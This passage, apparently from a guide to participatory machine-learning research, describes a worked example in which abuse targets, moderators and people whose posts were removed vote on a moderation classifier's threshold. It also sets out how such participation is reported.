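| Release of the trained model | Include, with the right to refuse | Others could use it to remove harmless posts |
| Technical training settings | None | The team can choose these by testing |
| The company's use of the classifier | None | The team has no power over it |

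The team recruits six targets of abuse, six people who have had posts removed and six moderators. In Pittsburgh, 15 of 23 participants completed every session, so the team expects about 12 of its 18 to stay. Paying each participant $25 an hour for four two-hour meetings would cost at most $3,600.

Suppose four people from each group remain and vote on the threshold with the Borda rule. The targets rank the options 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, and the people who have lost posts rank them in reverse. The moderators prefer 0.5, then 0.8, because at 0.2 they would have to read 410 flagged posts out of every 4,000 instead of 250. The 0.5 threshold wins with 16 points, against 12 for 0.8 and 8 for 0.2. It is also the software's default, but the team now has a reason to recommend it.

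The result depends on how much each group's vote counts. 0.2 wins once the targets hold more than 60 per cent of the vote, if the other two groups share the rest equally. A team that sets the weights after seeing the rankings could therefore choose the winner. The participants should set the weights first, as they did in Pittsburgh.

Mushkani proposes four minimum facts for any record of participation: the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. The team should add what participants could not change and what it turned down:

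> Eighteen people took part: six targets of online abuse, six people who had lost posts to moderation and six moderators. We recruited them through two charities and a trade union and paid them $25 an hour. Twelve stayed to the end, four from each group. Before labelling began, they rewrote our definition of abuse with us. They later chose our recommended threshold of 0.5 by a ranked vote in which each group counted equally. Most of the targets wanted a lower threshold. Participants could have stopped us from releasing the trained model. They allowed its release on condition that we publish the error rates with it. We turned down their proposal for a separate threshold for threats because we had too few examples to test it. They had no say in whether the company uses the classifier or what threshold it sets. All the participants live in the United States.

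A critic can use this account to argue that the targets should have had more votes or that the team should have collected more threats. A team that can't afford a panel can still interview eight people who have lost posts, as the abuse team did, and let their answers change the design. The team should then report that it consulted eight people and leave the word "participatory" out of the title.
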